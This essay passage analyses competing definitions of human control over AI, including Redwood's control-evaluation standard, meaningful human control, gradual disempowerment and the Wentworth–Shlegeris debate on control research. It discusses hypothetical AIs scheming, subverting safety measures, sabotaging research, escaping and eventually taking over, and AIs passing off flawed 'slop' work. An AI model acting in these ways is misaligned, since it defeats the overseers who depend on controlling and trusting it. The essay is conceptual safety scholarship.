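A different account of control comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one, based on a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

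They set two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. They mention a car that was driving itself in 2016 when it mistook a large white truck for the sky, and its driver died. The car could not act on any moral reasons its makers had for protecting drivers because it had the facts wrong. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace what the system did back to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

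Control requires more than having a person "in the loop". Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on has some effect on the result but lacks the information and options that control would require. A person may also make a real difference to what happens without understanding what the machine can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Redwood's definition would not reveal such a gap, because a deployment could be extremely safe even though no one could say who would be responsible if it failed.

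### Degrees of control, and whether control is good

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, treats control as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A driver controls a car directly, while a passenger with an obliging chauffeur controls it indirectly. A skilled driver has more robust control than a beginner because she can keep control in bad weather. Nyholm also distinguishes whether a thing follows our values, wishes or instructions from our ability to understand it, monitor it, intervene precisely, and change or stop it. Different people may hold different parts of this control. In a large company, one team might understand an AI, another might monitor it, and only a director might have the authority to turn it off.

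On this account, it makes little sense to ask simply whether an AI is under control. Redwood's definition covers one dimension of control fairly well, which is how robustly people can prevent certain results, and it tests this under worse conditions than most other accounts include. It measures the other dimensions only where they affect the risk.

Nyholm also doubts that more control is always better. Self-control is a virtue, and control over an AI that works as an extension of its user may be a form of it. But trying to control another person completely is wrong. He is sceptical that robots will become persons, yet he thinks that wanting full control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human would at least symbolise something wrong. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AIs is still desirable.

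Redwood's definition has the advantage of being narrow. Criminal law forbids killing without deciding how people should spend their lives, and a limit on outcomes could leave an AI similar freedom. The measures that enforce the limit might be harder to defend. It would be seriously wrong to watch a person constantly and hold the power to delete them. Carlsmith thinks AIs might well be moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally), and that if they are, nearly all the safety techniques he discusses raise disturbing ethical questions. The definition can't settle these questions, because a deployment can meet it even if nobody has the right to control the AI.

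According to Chin and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026 treats loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control. This account doesn't explain what human control is, so anyone who applies it to a difficult case also needs one of the other accounts.

### A confined AI that does nothing anyone wants

These accounts are easiest to tell apart in particular cases. The first is a superintelligence on a sealed computer, whose output nobody ever sees. It meets Redwood's limit on bad outcomes and fails only its requirement for a minimum level of usefulness.

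Chin and colleagues would probably credit the sealed AI's makers with some control, because their safety isn't guaranteed if somebody has to keep the computer sealed. But the makers presumably built the AI to get something from it, and they have not. The sealed AI also fails the tracking condition, because it can't respond to anyone's reasons or to any facts outside. Carlsmith would accept safety without the main benefits of superintelligence if necessary, but he calls it "costly non-failure" rather than victory.

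The usefulness floor doesn't completely repair the definition. An AI could ignore every request and write mathematical proofs on subjects of its own choosing, while a simple program checks each proof and releases only the correct ones. If the proofs are harmless and valuable enough to satisfy the floor, both of Redwood's conditions hold, although nobody has any say in what the AI does. This case supports the critic more clearly than the useless AI does, because her objection can't be just that the AI does too little.

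A developer could respond by defining usefulness as success on tasks that people assign. That definition would include some steering, at least over the choice of task. But the usefulness floor has no worst-case guarantee, so the AI might follow people's instructions for a year and then stop.

### An obedient AI and a ruinous order

In the second case, a minister orders an AI to sell his country's grain reserve. The AI has data showing that the next harvest will fail. It sells the grain at once, as instructed, and a famine follows.

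Most people would say that the minister controlled the AI, because it obeyed the order. Under Redwood's definition, the AI was not controlled if mass starvation is on the list of unacceptable outcomes, because the limit has to hold for every strategy the AI could carry out, including obedience. The definition is therefore sometimes stricter than the everyday idea of control, as well as sometimes looser. But a control evaluation might easily miss the problem, because the red team plays the AI and not the minister. If the order had only bankrupted the ministry, and bankruptcy was not on the list, the deployment could count as controlled.

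Chin and colleagues hold that whether the minister was in control depends on the level. He set a goal and achieved it, so he controlled the sale. He presumably also wanted the country to have enough to eat, but he did not control that, and the people who went hungry controlled neither outcome.

The tracing condition is easily met here, because everyone knows who gave the order. If the minister cared about preventing famine, the AI failed to track his reasons, since it ignored the fact most relevant to that aim. If he wanted the famine, the case is harder, because it depends on whose moral reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the designers of a system as well as the people who deploy it, so they need not accept the minister's wishes as the only standard. Carlsmith would not call the AI rogue in either case, because he reserves that word for behaviour that neither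 the user nor the designer intended.

### A society that passes every test

The third case is the most serious for Redwood's definition. Kulveit and his co-authors argued in 2025 that people could gradually lose control of their civilisation without any AI attacking them. In Chin and colleagues' summary, the incentives within economies, cultures and states could pull each away from what people want, until people were "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs.

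Suppose every AI in such a society has passed a perfectly accurate control evaluation. Suppose also that 50 agencies each have a plan for switching off their AI, and that every plan relies on the same 200 clerks, who still know how to do the work by hand. Any one agency could manage without its AI, but the 50 could not all do so at once. Testers who examine the agencies one at a time will correctly pass them all.

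Someone could apply the definition to a whole society and add "people can no longer run their institutions" to the list. The definition allows this, but the test doesn't suit it. A red team can't simulate the next 30 years of a country's politics, and there may be no hostile AI for it to play, since the harm comes from thousands of reasonable decisions to let a machine do something better and more cheaply.

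Chin and colleagues can say directly what has gone wrong in this society, which is that people have become less able to set goals and achieve them. They give examples closer to the present, such as courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI and journals swamped with fake papers. Whether the society has meaningful human control depends largely on its officials. If they approve whatever the AI recommends by reflex, an investigator can find a name on every decision, but none of the people named were in control.

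Carlsmith would not call this a loss of control, because he doesn't count voluntary transfers of power to AIs. He does think such transfers make a later takeover easier, since AIs that already run the police and the army have less left to seize. The International AI Safety Report's idea of a passive loss of control, by contrast, describes this society well.

| Account | Confined, useless AI | Obedient AI, ruinous order | Society that passes every test |
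|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's limit on outcomes | Controlled | Not controlled, if the ruin is on the list | Each deployment is controlled |
| Chin and colleagues | Control over safety, but not over the goals people built the AI for | Control over the order, but not over its purpose | Control is slipping away |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking | Passes tracing, and usually fails tracking | Fails if officials only approve by reflex |
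| Nyholm | Easy to stop, impossible to steer | Follows instructions, perhaps not values | Hard to understand or stop |
| International AI Safety Report | No loss of control | No loss of control | A passive loss of control |

Kulveit and his co-authors recommend estimating how much influence people have lost, preventing AIs from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence. Those estimates would need a different kind of test from a control evaluation. For instance, researchers might check whether a government can still carry out a popular policy that its AI systems advise against.

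### Wentworth's objection and Shlegeris's reply

John Wentworth makes a related complaint that doesn't require any theory of control. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argues that even if preventing catastrophe is the right aim, control researchers may be trying to prevent the wrong catastrophes. In his simplified picture of the future, companies first have AIs of roughly human ability and later have superintelligence. Control researchers hope to use the earlier AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

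Wentworth expects this to fail even if the AI isn't scheming. The early AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company's researchers can't easily check a method for aligning a superintelligence, because they would have to build one to test it. They may ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get plausible arguments with fatal errors, since persuading a few researchers is easier than solving the problem. Even if they establish that the AI isn't scheming, its answer may still be wrong. They then build the superintelligence using the flawed method, with catastrophic results.

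He accepts that many researchers put the chance of successful scheming by early AIs at 2% to 20%, and calls that range sensible, but he still expects little from preventing it. Suppose, for illustration, that early AIs have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by scheming, and that if people survive this, later AIs have an 80% chance of causing one. The total risk is 82%, and perfect control of the early AIs would reduce it only to 80%. If the later risk were 20%, perfect control would remove a much larger share of the total risk, reducing it from 28% to 20%.

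Shlegeris replied that these were reasonable limitations but a poor argument for giving control less than about a fifth of AI safety research effort. He thinks it is robustly good to stop early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, and that escaped AIs might force developers to build uncontrollable superintelligences they would otherwise have avoided. In effect, he denies that the two risks are independent. If preventing sabotage also lowered the later risk in the example from 80% to 70%, the total would fall from 82% to 70%. He has not defended a numerical estimate in detail, partly because doing so would require forecasting how AI development will go.

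About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed but had not yet argued about it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. The exchange therefore doesn't settle how much effort control research deserves.

Wentworth's argument has much less bearing on the definition of control. If he is right, fewer people should work on control, but a claim that a deployment is controlled would still be clear and might still be true. Similarly, if floods do most of the damage in a town, it may need more money for flood walls, but "fireproof" still has a clear meaning and a building there can still be fireproof.

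The definition may cover more of Wentworth's concern than the research does. Redwood's standard, as his essay quotes it, has to hold "even if" the AIs try to subvert the safety measures, so it also applies to AIs that mean no harm. Suppose a company lists "we build a superintelligence because we accepted a false safety argument" as an unacceptable outcome. Submitting slop in good faith is one of the strategies open to an AI. If the company would probably accept the slop and act on it within the period, the deployment is not controlled.

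But testing for this would be hard. A red team can check whether reviewers catch errors that it understands, but it can't knowingly plant the errors Wentworth fears most, which nobody on the team would recognise. Shlegeris also limits control research more than the definition requires by leaving out the problem of getting useful research from an AI that isn't scheming.

### The definition on Carnap's four criteria

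Redwood's definition does best on exactness. It still has borderline cases, but the rival accounts leave more open. Chin and colleagues let the context determine what "reliably" means, and applying the tracking condition requires first deciding which moral reasons are relevant. Carnap required only that the new concept be more exact than the old one, and Redwood's easily is.

The test-based definition is also fairly simple. A newcomer can understand the basic idea from one sentence, though the full version needs six terms. Chin and colleagues' account needs goals at several levels, the people who set them, the systems that pursue them and the four requirements. Carnap used simplicity mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise equally good, so the test-based definition's simplicity counts for little if critics want something it leaves out.

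Whether a concept is fruitful depends on its purpose. Carnap had scientific laws and logical theorems in mind, but Pinder points out that the new concept of a planet was fruitful because it gave astronomers a standard way to classify objects. He proposes judging fruitfulness by the aims of the people who introduce a concept. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted to help companies decide whether they could safely use early powerful AIs. The definition has been productive for that aim because it gives developers something to test, lets them put a statistical bound on the result, and shows why two AIs that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that it is less productive for superintelligence, and it would be of very little use to someone who studies how democracies lose control of their own institutions.

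The test-based definition is weakest on similarity to the ordinary concept of control. It matches everyday judgement about an AI that seizes a power grid and about a weak one that can do no damage, but not about the minister's AI, the one that writes whatever proofs it likes, or the society that gradually loses control of its institutions. Carnap would have allowed differences this large for the sake of a more useful concept, as he did when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. But no urgent question about whales depended on the old concept of fish, whereas people still need the old concept of control to ask who will decide what happens to them.

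AI researchers could keep "control" for the test-based sense and use "steering" for people's ability to direct an AI. Astronomers likewise avoided confusion by introducing the term "dwarf planet" when they stopped calling Pluto a planet. A company that reported on control and steering separately would have to admit it if it had evidence only for control.
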